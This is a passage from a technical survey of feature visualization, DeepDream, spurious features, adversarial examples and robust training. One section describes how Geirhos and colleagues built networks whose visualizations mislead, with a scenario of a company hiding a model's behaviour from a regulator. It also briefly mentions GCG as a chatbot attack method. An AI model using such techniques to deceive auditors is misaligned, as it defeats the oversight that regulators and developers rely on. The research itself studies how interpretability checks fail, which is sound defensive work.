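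The best evidence that the training set shapes DeepDream's images comes from running the same algorithm on networks trained on different data. Networks trained on Places, MIT's collection of scene photographs, tend to produce buildings and landscapes. The artist Mario Klingemann trained a network on album covers, with "skull" as one of the categories, and it tended to turn faces into skulls.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also ran the zooming version from random noise with a Places network. They described the result as purely the network's own. No photograph contributes to it, but the choice of layer, the random shifts and the octaves all affect the picture. The starting noise may also influence which of the network's patterns appear.

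### The dumbbells with arms

The June post also contains ordinary class images, which the researchers made from noise with a regularizer that kept neighbouring pixels correlated. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but with a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

An arm can raise a classifier's confidence in "dumbbell" just as a starfish's colours and outline do for "starfish", although the arm is not part of the dumbbell. If an arm is visible in 80% of the training photographs of dumbbells and in 5% of the others, seeing one multiplies the odds of "dumbbell" by 16. Nothing in the training distinguishes the dumbbell from the arm, and relying on the arm improves accuracy on test photographs from the same source, so the usual test would not expose the problem.

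Associating arms with dumbbells is a different error from giving static a high score. Arms do occur in photographs of dumbbells, whereas static resembles nothing in the training set. Finding high-scoring static takes a search, but the arm association could cause mistakes on ordinary pictures, such as missing a dumbbell on a rack or labeling a bare arm "dumbbell". Developers can weaken the association by adding photographs of dumbbells on racks and of arms without dumbbells, but this would not train the network on static.

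The arm probably did not come from the regularizer, since a rule about neighbouring pixels contains no information about weightlifters. *Feature Visualization* notes that the 2015 work also tried a statistical model for class images, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a model of small patches of real photographs. That model might supply skin colour, but it is unlikely to put an arm in the right place.

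The dumbbell images are therefore good evidence that arms helped raise this network's score for "dumbbell". They do not show how much an arm contributes, or whether the network would recognize a dumbbell without one. The researchers also picked the example, so it doesn't show how many classes have the same problem. Finding out whether a companion feature causes errors requires testing the network on real pictures, which the post doesn't report.

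Nguyen's group tested a program that writes captions for images. They searched for images that would make it output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the program's caption still mentioned a bird. The optimized images suggested that the program associated branches with birds, and the edited photograph confirmed it.

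Later studies looked for companion features throughout ImageNet. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real pictures that show the companion without the object, but that four classifiers all assign to the object's class. One such feature is hands for the class "king snake", much like the arm and the dumbbell. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) asked online workers to judge whether the features a network uses for a class belong to the object. For "projectile", adding noise to a feature they judged irrelevant cut the network's accuracy by 23 percentage points, while adding the same noise to a feature of the object did not reduce it.

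Newer models still have this problem. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five models that accept both images and text on 100 ImageNet classes. GPT-4 proposed 32 possible companions for each class, and the researchers measured how much better each model recognized the object when a companion was present. For dumbbells, each model's largest gap was between 6 and 12.7 percentage points, with companions such as a yoga block or a fitness tracker. Picking the largest of 32 gaps exaggerates the effect, so a gap of 6 points is weak evidence. The result for the black grouse is more convincing because grass produced the largest gap for all five models, from 14.7 to 18 points.

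### DeepDream in art, and later uses of the name

When Google released the code, *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) invited people to post their pictures with the tag #deepdream. Apps soon let anyone make such pictures without programming. Bailey recalls that the pictures filled social media for about a month and then quickly became kitsch. Mordvintsev disagreed that the method was used up, and said he was still finding new patterns in the same network by being more selective about what to amplify.

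Artists who kept working with DeepDream mostly tried to avoid the dogs. Klingemann trained his own networks and also switched off selected activations, which produced unusual textures. Mike Tyka, who co-wrote the June post, went back to images of single classes, such as a tarantula and an artichoke, and smoothed them with a bilateral filter. In *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), he announced that he would show three of these pieces at an exhibition of neural network art in San Francisco.

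Google Open Source's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes DeepDream as having grown into "a small art movement". The post distinguishes DeepDream from later research, which aimed to show what individual neurons detect. That research led to Lucid, a software library that makes both kinds of picture.

The name has since spread to other methods. In fchollet's *Deep Dream* (2016), an example for the Keras software library, the search can already target specific units instead of whole layers. According to a reference page from EPFL, "dreaming" now covers a set of related methods for generating images that produce a desired activation. Researchers also use the word for searches over a language model's input text, so a paper with "dreaming" in its title may not involve photographs or squared activations.

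## How far feature visualizations can be trusted

To see what a unit responds to, a researcher can run the training photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most, which are called dataset examples. This is simpler than optimizing an image, but Olah and colleagues claim in *Feature Visualization* that an optimized image separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause.

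Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Almost every photograph that activates it will also contain a muzzle and fur, and many will contain grass, so we cannot tell from the photographs alone which of these the unit responds to. A search that starts from noise adds only what raises the activation, so it should produce eyes and no grass. By this reasoning, the arm in the dumbbell images is also a cause, since it helped raise the score.

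Olah's group did not claim that one image is enough, and their article includes a case in which one misleads. The optimized image for a certain unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimized several images at once and penalized them for being alike. For each image they computed

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) · aⱼ(p)

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p and the sum runs over all positions. G records which channels fire in the same places, wherever those places are, so it describes an image's texture more than its layout. The penalty was the cosine similarity between the G of one image and the G of another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples agreed. One of them was a spoon whose colour and texture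 resembled dog fur.

The optimized images had to be checked against photographs. Olah and colleagues warn that penalizing similarity between the images can make them differ by adding unrelated features, such as eyes.

### Predicting a unit's response

If optimized images isolate causes, they should help people predict what a unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw images optimized with Olah's method to activate a channel strongly, and others optimized to activate it as little as possible. They then judged which of two photographs activated the channel more. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

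In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time when guided by optimized images, where guessing would give 50%. With real photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, the same people chose correctly 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who got 91% right with photographs and 72% with optimized images. Experts did no better than lay people. Results were also similar whether the researchers drew the channels at random or picked ones that looked especially easy to interpret, so the published examples of feature visualization are probably not much better than the rest.

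One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a network is to explain what it does with natural images. That is fair if the aim is prediction, but it leaves the claim about causes untested. If a unit responds to eyes, someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs will correctly pick the dog over the teapot without knowing that the eyes matter. Knowing what usually appears alongside the cause helps on this task as much as knowing the cause.

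Such comments from reviewers and audiences led the same group to design a harder task. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. They made two versions, placing the square where it lowers the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to pick the version that still activates the unit strongly, which requires some idea of which part of the photograph the unit responds to. The study used 323 online participants and two experts, who were the paper's first two authors. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference image.

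| Reference images | Which photograph activates the unit? (Borowski and colleagues) | Which part of it matters? (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | About 50% | 60% |

On the harder task, photographs lost their advantage and were about as helpful as optimized images. Even people with no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because the important part of a photograph is often its main object. Two simple rules that don't depend on the unit are each right 63% of the time: always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible, and always choosing the version whose square hides the less varied area.

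The task may be too hard to distinguish good visualizations from mediocre ones. Accuracy was no higher than 67% even when the researchers blurred each reference photograph except for the patch that mattered most to the unit, which nearly gives away the answer. Experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than online participants. A square of fixed size also cannot separate features that overlap, such as fur and the shape of a head. Still, the task tests the ability that Olah's group claimed for optimized images, and those images gave people no measurable advantage over photographs.

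### Networks altered to mislead

People may fail to understand a feature visualization even when it is accurate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether the visualizations themselves are reliable, and began by building networks for which they are not.

They started with a GoogLeNet unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of a feature visualization search. Then they wired these into a new unit A, which in effect computes

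A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large constant. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 2. Since E is 1, the first term is zero and the second is 8, so A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During a search E is 0, the second term is zero and A equals D. The gradient then comes only from the donut unit, and the search produces a donut.

The researchers did this for every class. They could assign the visualizations to the wrong classes at will, or make a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.49% of the time.

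Their other method needs no classifier. An optimized image usually activates a unit far more than any photograph does, so they added a term to each unit that is zero at the activations photographs produce and switches on above that range. Optimization pushes the activation into the higher range, where the added term controls what the visualization shows. In one layer of a ResNet-50 network, all 512 units then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

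Geirhos and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company hides part of a model's behaviour from a regulator in this way, but say it may rarely be plausible. The company would need full control of the network, and the auditor would have to use a fixed, known method. An auditor who also looked at dataset examples would see feathers for unit A, though the researchers note that people can manipulate those too.

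### How ordinary networks process optimized images

The altered networks process photographs and optimized images along different routes. To test whether ordinary networks do something similar, Geirhos and colleagues made optimized images for the classes of an unaltered GoogLeNet. In each layer, they compared the activations from these images with those from photographs, using rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units strongly and the same units weakly. They rescaled the correlation so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity of photographs of different classes.

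In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that an optimized cat image was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as to one of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

Olah's claim predicts part of this gap. Photographs of airplanes usually contain sky, which an image that isolated the cause would leave out, so the optimized image should resemble an airplane photograph less than another airplane photograph does. But it should still resemble the airplane photograph more than a photograph of a pizza does, and in most layers it did not. The test covers one network, one method and only the class scores in the last layer, so it does not show that visualizations of units in the middle of the network have the same fault.

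### What a maximum implies about other inputs

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well the results of a perfect search would predict a function's value at other inputs. Such a search would find the input where the function is highest and, if the search also looks for the minimum, the input where it is lowest, along with the function's values at both. Guessing halfway between these values can never be wrong by more than half the range. The researchers proved that for neural networks, including trained ones, no way of using the two inputs guarantees a smaller error.

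An example with a single input number x between 0 and 1 shows why. One function stays near 0 until x is almost 1, then rises sharply to 1. Another rises sharply to nearly 1 just after x = 0 and stays there. Both are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so they have the same visualization, yet at x = 0.5 one is about 0 and the other about 1. Any guess at the output for x = 0.5 based only on the visualization is therefore off by about 0.5 or more for one of them.

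Feature visualization can fail to distinguish even simple weighted sums of two pixel values. If each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, (3x₁ + x₂)/4 and (x₁ + 3x₂)/4 both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1). At (1, 0) the first is 0.75 and the second is 0.25, so the visualization does not reveal whether the value there is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. The optimized image shows only that both weights are positive. With a limit on the image's overall magnitude instead, which Erhan's group used, the best image would reveal the whole function.

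The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It covers every possible input, including static, and assumes that the user has only one maximum and one minimum. Researchers usually have several images per unit, dataset examples and some knowledge of the surrounding layers. Training also does not necessarily produce functions as awkward as those in the proof. Borowski's participants were right 82% of the time with optimized images. This does not contradict the theorem, because they were judging photographs at the two ends of each unit's range.

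Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to come up with hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods. Olah and colleagues had already written that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own. The two groups disagree more about whether an image by itself shows what a network does with photographs than about how to use the images.

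### Methods chosen for readable results

An essay on the Explainable Intelligent Systems website, also called *Feature Visualization*, points out that researchers adjust the search that finds pixels to raise an activation, and keep changes that make the pictures easier to understand. Recognizable results are therefore partly a product of selection. The essay compares this to trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. Because researchers tuned the method to produce understandable pictures, those pictures cannot establish that units detect features people understand.

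The objection is partly right, especially about the removal of fine patterns, which researchers treat as noise although nobody has shown that networks ignore such patterns in photographs. But tuning one method for all units does not determine what each picture contains. If the same settings produce feathers for one unit and a donut for another, the difference must come from the network. Selection can explain why the pictures look natural, and may explain why researchers see one clear feature in a unit that responds to several, but not which feature appears.

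Checking what a visualization appears to show by other methods avoids much of the problem. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) extracted features from the activations of a small image classifier and optimized an image for one of them. The image showed the dimpled surface of a golf ball. Flovik then checked which parts of real photographs activated the features, and edited the classifier's weights to test the features' effects. Suppressing a "church" feature cut the accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes, a result that doesn't depend on what the optimized images looked like.

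### The search for text

Researchers have tried to do the same for language models, where the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a search can adjust those numbers by following the gradient, but it usually ends at numbers that match no token, and the nearest real token may barely activate the unit. Trying every input is impossible, since 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 2 × 10⁵⁶ prompts.

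Most current methods build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for attacking chatbots. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much the activation would change if each token in the prompt were replaced with each token in the vocabulary. It picks random replacements from those with the best estimates, runs the model on each altered prompt to measure the real change, keeps the best prompt and repeats. The estimates are poor because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) found that the replacements that raised the activation came almost evenly from all parts of the ranking by estimate, although the top supplied a disproportionate share of the total gain.

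Left to itself, GCG usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), searches for the prompt t that maximizes

f(t) + (λ/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | the tokens before it)

where f(t) is the activation, n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. The average of −log p is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. EPO uses eight values of λ at once and keeps the best prompt for each, so the user gets a range of prompts from fluent ones with low activations to gibberish with high ones.

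In one test, the researchers searched for a prompt that would make the model Pythia-12B predict "dog". They banned "dog" from the prompt, because otherwise the search often repeated it. A fairly fluent prompt about "animaux" that can "quickly startle your" gave "dog" a lead of 0.97 logits over the next most likely token, with a cross-entropy of about 4.5. The highest lead was 4.62 logits, from a prompt close to gibberish with a cross-entropy of about 9.8. Ordinary text of the same length has an average cross-entropy of 3.7.

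One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". Some of the best prompts EPO found strung several such phrases together, as in "ie example, if", which a search through ordinary text would be unlikely to find. At a typical level of fluency, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs, so a single run can miss most of what a neuron responds to. For random directions in the model's activations, EPO did slightly worse than a search through 100 million tokens once the prompts had to be reasonably fluent.

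Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so later studies mostly target the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 205 latents, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO reached a higher activation than the best dataset example for 95% of the latents. The upper limit is generous, though. In Thompson and colleagues' measurements on a different model, a cross-entropy of 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average for short texts. Graham and colleagues improved EPO slightly by having a second language model occasionally rewrite its prompts. In a small check,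 human ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy.

Some of the researchers' searches corrected earlier descriptions of latents. One latent had a misleading label in a public database, and the optimized prompts showed that it responds mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o, given the label and the dataset examples, wrote prompts that activated the latent much less than the optimized ones did.

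The search can also raise a score in unhelpful ways. In another task, the researchers asked for a sentence that would make a model more likely to call a politician's healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a jumble about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin complaint. Someone who saw only the score would assume the search had found a reason to doubt the plan.

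ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues propose, keeps several separate groups of prompts so that one early success does not displace the others. It starts from text that is likely under the model, then combines GCG's replacements with replacements that the model generates. On 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% and than EPO for 79%. GCG beat EPO for 63% of the latents in this study, whereas EPO beat GCG for 92% in *ContextBench*. Most of that difference probably arises because Cardoso and colleagues allowed gibberish when scoring prompts, while *ContextBench* mostly excluded it.

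Cardoso and colleagues also question whether fluency is worth pursuing. Three raters judged how clearly the prompts for 60 latents showed each latent's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not improve the ratings, while prompts with higher activations tended to get better ones. With images, by contrast, a search without a regularizer produces static. A likely reason is that nearly every token is readable on its own, while a single pixel is not, so searching over tokens already has some of the effect of a regularizer. However, the raters saw an explanation and dataset examples for each latent, and gave the top score only to prompts that matched the examples. The ratings therefore measure how well a prompt illustrates a known pattern, and a prompt that revealed something new about a latent would have scored lower.

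### What a recognizable maximum is evidence of

If a search with a simple regularizer produces fur for some unit, the network must contain something that detects fur and feeds into that unit, because the regularizer contains no information about fur. Only tests on photographs can show that this connection matters in normal use. Geirhos's altered network contained a donut detector connected to unit A, but the connection was switched off whenever the input was a photograph.

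Even when the connection is active, the unit may respond to many other things. Olah's group found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The Pythia neuron's activations above 5 come mainly from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts activate it up to that level. Weaker responses can matter more in practice than the peak. Suppose a unit reaches 10 for fur, which appears in one photograph in a thousand, and 4 for grass, which appears in one in ten. Grass then adds 0.4 to the unit's average activation and fur adds 0.01, but the optimized image shows fur.

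To support the claim that a unit responds only to fur, a researcher has to look at inputs that activate it moderately. Dataset examples can cover the whole range of moderate activations, but maximizing the unit's output produces only inputs that activate it strongly.

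## Classifiers trained to resist attack, and human and animal vision

Regularizers make optimized images recognizable by restricting the search, but the classifier still gives high scores to static. Developers can also train the classifier so that small changes to a picture do not alter the label it assigns. Gradient ascent on such a robust classifier tends to produce recognizable objects without the penalties, random shifts and learned image models that ordinary classifiers need.

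### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimizes a network's average error on labelled photographs. Adversarial training minimizes its error on the worst nearby version of each photograph. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

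Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a photograph, y for its label and L for the classification error. S is the set of changes δ an attacker may make, such as all changes that move no pixel value by more than 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mądry's group used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner maximization, the search for an adversarial perturbation. PGD repeatedly moves the pixel values a little in the direction that raises the error and pulls back any that pass the limit. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture, which keeps its original label. With seven search steps for each picture, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

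Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by adding up weighted pixel values. One pixel is 0.9 in cat pictures and 0.1 in dog pictures. Another 1,000 pixels are each only 0.01 higher in cat pictures on average, so their sum is 10 higher. Ordinary training uses both differences. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.02 can shift the sum by 20, enough to make a cat's sum look like a dog's. The same change has almost no effect on the single strong pixel. Adversarial training therefore teaches the classifier to ignore the 1,000 weak pixels. This removes the weights that Goodfellow's linearity argument relies on, those spread over many pixels that barely differ between the classes.

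The inner search may miss the worst change. When Mądry's group restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, they found many separate peaks with nearly the same error. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would find much higher peaks, though they could not rule out isolated higher ones. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still labelled 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. These networks had to be considerably larger than networks that only classify unaltered pictures.

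### Gradient ascent on a robust classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied activation maximization to a ResNet-50 that they had trained on ImageNet to resist changes of size up to 3, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A change of size 3 spread evenly over a picture moves each value by about 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

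To make a picture of class y, they started from a random image x₀ and looked for the image x that solves

minimize L(x, y) subject to ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40

in 60 steps of length 1. Minimizing this error is the same as maximizing the logarithm of the class probability. They added no penalty, random shifts or generator. The starting images were not plain noise, however. The researchers drew them from a normal distribution fitted to shrunken training photographs of the class, so they already had something of its colours and coarse layout.

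The resulting pictures are varied and show recognizable objects, and the published samples were chosen at random. On ImageNet, the pictures reached an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. But the Inception Score comes from an ordinary classifier, and rises when that classifier is confident about each picture and the labels vary. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often make other networks confident too. On FID, which measures distance from real photographs, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4, so theirs are much less like photographs.

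The starting image mattered less in another of their demonstrations. They trained a robust classifier on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, then started from a photograph of one group and raised the score of another. The search took 500 steps and could move up to a distance of 300 from the photograph. This limit hardly restricted the search, since two 224 × 224 images can be at most about 388 apart and, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The results still resembled the target group.

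A robust classifier can still rely on the wrong feature. Santurkar's group trained one to tell horses from zebras, using adversarial training that limited the change to each pixel value. When they tried to turn zebras into horses, the results were unconvincing, and the classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. This resembles the weightlifter's arm in the dumbbell images. Small changes to the pixels cannot remove a blue sky, so adversarial training does not teach the classifier to ignore it.

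Researchers have since combined robust classifiers with image generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used one to steer a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, and reported better pictures than with an ordinary classifier. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller changes to keep its accuracy high. Fort and Whitaker later produced recognizable pictures from ordinary CLIP models, without robust training or a generator.

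### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The faint clue in the cat and dog example is useful for classification, but a person looking at a few pictures would never notice it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain many such clues and that ordinary networks learn to use them. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes each image within the allowed limit to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful, but the attacker can bring its average to zero or below.

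They tested the idea with a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take each training picture, for example a cat, and choose a new label for it, for example "dog".
3. Use PGD to change the picture slightly, by at most 0.5 in total size, until the network labels it "dog". People still see a cat.
4. Store the altered picture with the label "dog".
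5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, the researchers picked the new labels at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet classes |
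|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The pictures labelled "dog" in the new network's training set looked like something else to a person, except when a random label happened to match, yet the network recognized many real dogs. It must have learned the faint patterns that PGD had added to make the first network answer "dog", and those patterns must also occur in photographs of dogs. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 classes in the nine groups. If the test photographs had the same proportions, always answering "dog" would be right 58% of the time.

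The version with the next label is the stricter test. With random labels, PGD could have added traces of recognizable features, such as a slightly more dog-like shape, and the new network could have learned from them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. When every cat has the label "deer", a network that relied on recognizable features would call real cats "deer" and do worse than chance.

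Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that is closer to a collection of fooling images. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until an ordinary network's last hidden layer had nearly the same activations as for a particular photograph, then gave the result that photograph's label. The pictures did not resemble the photographs, but a new network trained on them still labelled 45.6% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When they repeated the procedure with a robust network, the pictures did resemble the photographs, and a network trained on them reached 84.1%.

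This supports one of the two explanations left open earlier, that static people cannot match to its label contains real features they cannot see. Static that a network labels "robin" may contain patterns that distinguish photographs of robins from other photographs. If so, the network's response to them is not a malfunction. The evidence is indirect because the search copied a photograph's activations instead of maximizing the score for a class, and a fooling image can activate the same features far more strongly than any photograph does.

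Ilyas and colleagues argue that a regularizer that makes feature visualizations understandable may hide patterns that the network uses. If a network relies on non-robust features, a picture cannot both make sense to people and be faithful to the network. They conclude that developers who want both have to change how they train the network.

### Evidence that some attacks exploit defects

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial perturbations contain no useful pattern. He attacked one network f while requiring ten other networks f₁, f₂, …, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, to keep the correct label:

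minimize L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, the attack fooled f 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled f 99.6% of the time and the new network 52.1%. Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations from the first attack, moving each label to the next class. A network trained on the relabelled images classified 2.5% of real photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when he used ordinary PGD. It had learned the visible features rather than the perturbations, and gave 75.9% of the photographs the label of the next class.

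He also built a task in which no faint pattern is useful. Every picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 then altered its answer on almost all test pictures. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability here came from memorizing wrong labels.

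In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original group replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that removing defects will not be enough as long as some do. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between patterns that fool several networks and patterns that help classify photographs, since his perturbations do neither.

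A later objection is that these patterns may be useful only to classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one version of CIFAR-10 from the features of an ordinary network and another from those of a robust network. They trained networks on each version in four ways, one with labels and three without, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. In the worst of the four, the version with non-robust features gave 30.7% of the accuracy of training on real pictures, and the robust version gave 79.1%. The non-robust features therefore contain little general information about a picture, but they are real regularities, because they still predict the labels of real photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some may be small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

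Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. They altered pictures with either ordinary PGD or Nakkiran's method, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, 95.1% of the pictures altered with ordinary PGD kept the attacker's label, compared with only 3.9% of those altered with Nakkiran's method. Of those altered with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% went back to the correct label.

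Feature visualization uses similar random transformations, so it probably suppresses patterns that exploit one network's defects more than it suppresses useful patterns that people cannot see. Crawford and colleagues also found that many of the smallest successful perturbations exploit defects, while larger ones mostly use features of the data. Gradient searches for fooling images make far larger changes, which suggests that they also use features of the data, although the experiments did not test this.

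### What robustness costs and where it ends

Ignoring useful patterns makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues measured this for CIFAR-10 networks, one of which they trained against changes of size 0.5:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

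Robust training reduced accuracy more on ImageNet. Santurkar's group made their pictures with a robust network that labels only 45% of photographs correctly, whereas AlexNet, a much older and simpler network, labels 57.4% correctly.

Later CIFAR-10 networks combine robustness with higher accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten from a March 2026 snapshot of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. One labels 88.74% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 66.10% after AutoAttack changes each pixel value by up to 8/255. Another gets 93.69% and 63.89%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 RobustBench networks for this type of attack, so 66.10% may not be the record. Both networks mislabel more than a third of the altered pictures, although people would barely notice the changes and the task has only ten classes.

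These figures apply only to changes of the kind and size that the attacker is allowed to make. Crawford and colleagues report that the robustness of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks breaks down when the changes are large enough to alter a picture's predictive features, at about 32/255 per pixel value. Attacks that exploit defects remained difficult even at that size.

Robust training constrains a classifier's outputs only within a set distance of each training image. For Santurkar's ImageNet network that distance was 3, while photographs are typically about 130 apart. The search for new pictures went up to 40 from its starting image, and the search on nine groups could go up to 300. The training did not guarantee recognizable results at those distances, so they are an experimental finding. The gradient searches also started from a photograph or an image with the typical colours of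 a class, so the results do not rule out unrecognizable images with equally high scores elsewhere. Hein's theorem about scaled-up inputs also applies to robust ReLU networks.

Adversarial training is hard to extend to larger distances because it assumes that a picture close to a photograph of a cat still shows a cat. This is safe for tiny changes, but a large enough change can turn the cat into a dog, making the training label wrong. A reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that a developer would have to ask people to label pictures far from the photographs, which is slow and expensive.

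Researchers also disagree about whether robust classifiers see pictures as people do. Santurkar and colleagues hoped that robustness might bring machine learning closer to human judgment, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an encouraging case from Mądry's group. To fool the group's robust MNIST network, a search had to make visible changes, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 so that it became a 7 or a 4. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that a robust classifier does not necessarily categorize images as people do. The study used four robust ImageNet classifiers to generate its images and 17 others as further tests.

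### Searching for images that drive a brain

Animals and people also respond to any picture they see, so researchers can search for the pictures that produce the strongest response. Researchers can't get a gradient from a brain, so they either record its response to each candidate picture or train a model to predict those responses and follow the model's gradient.

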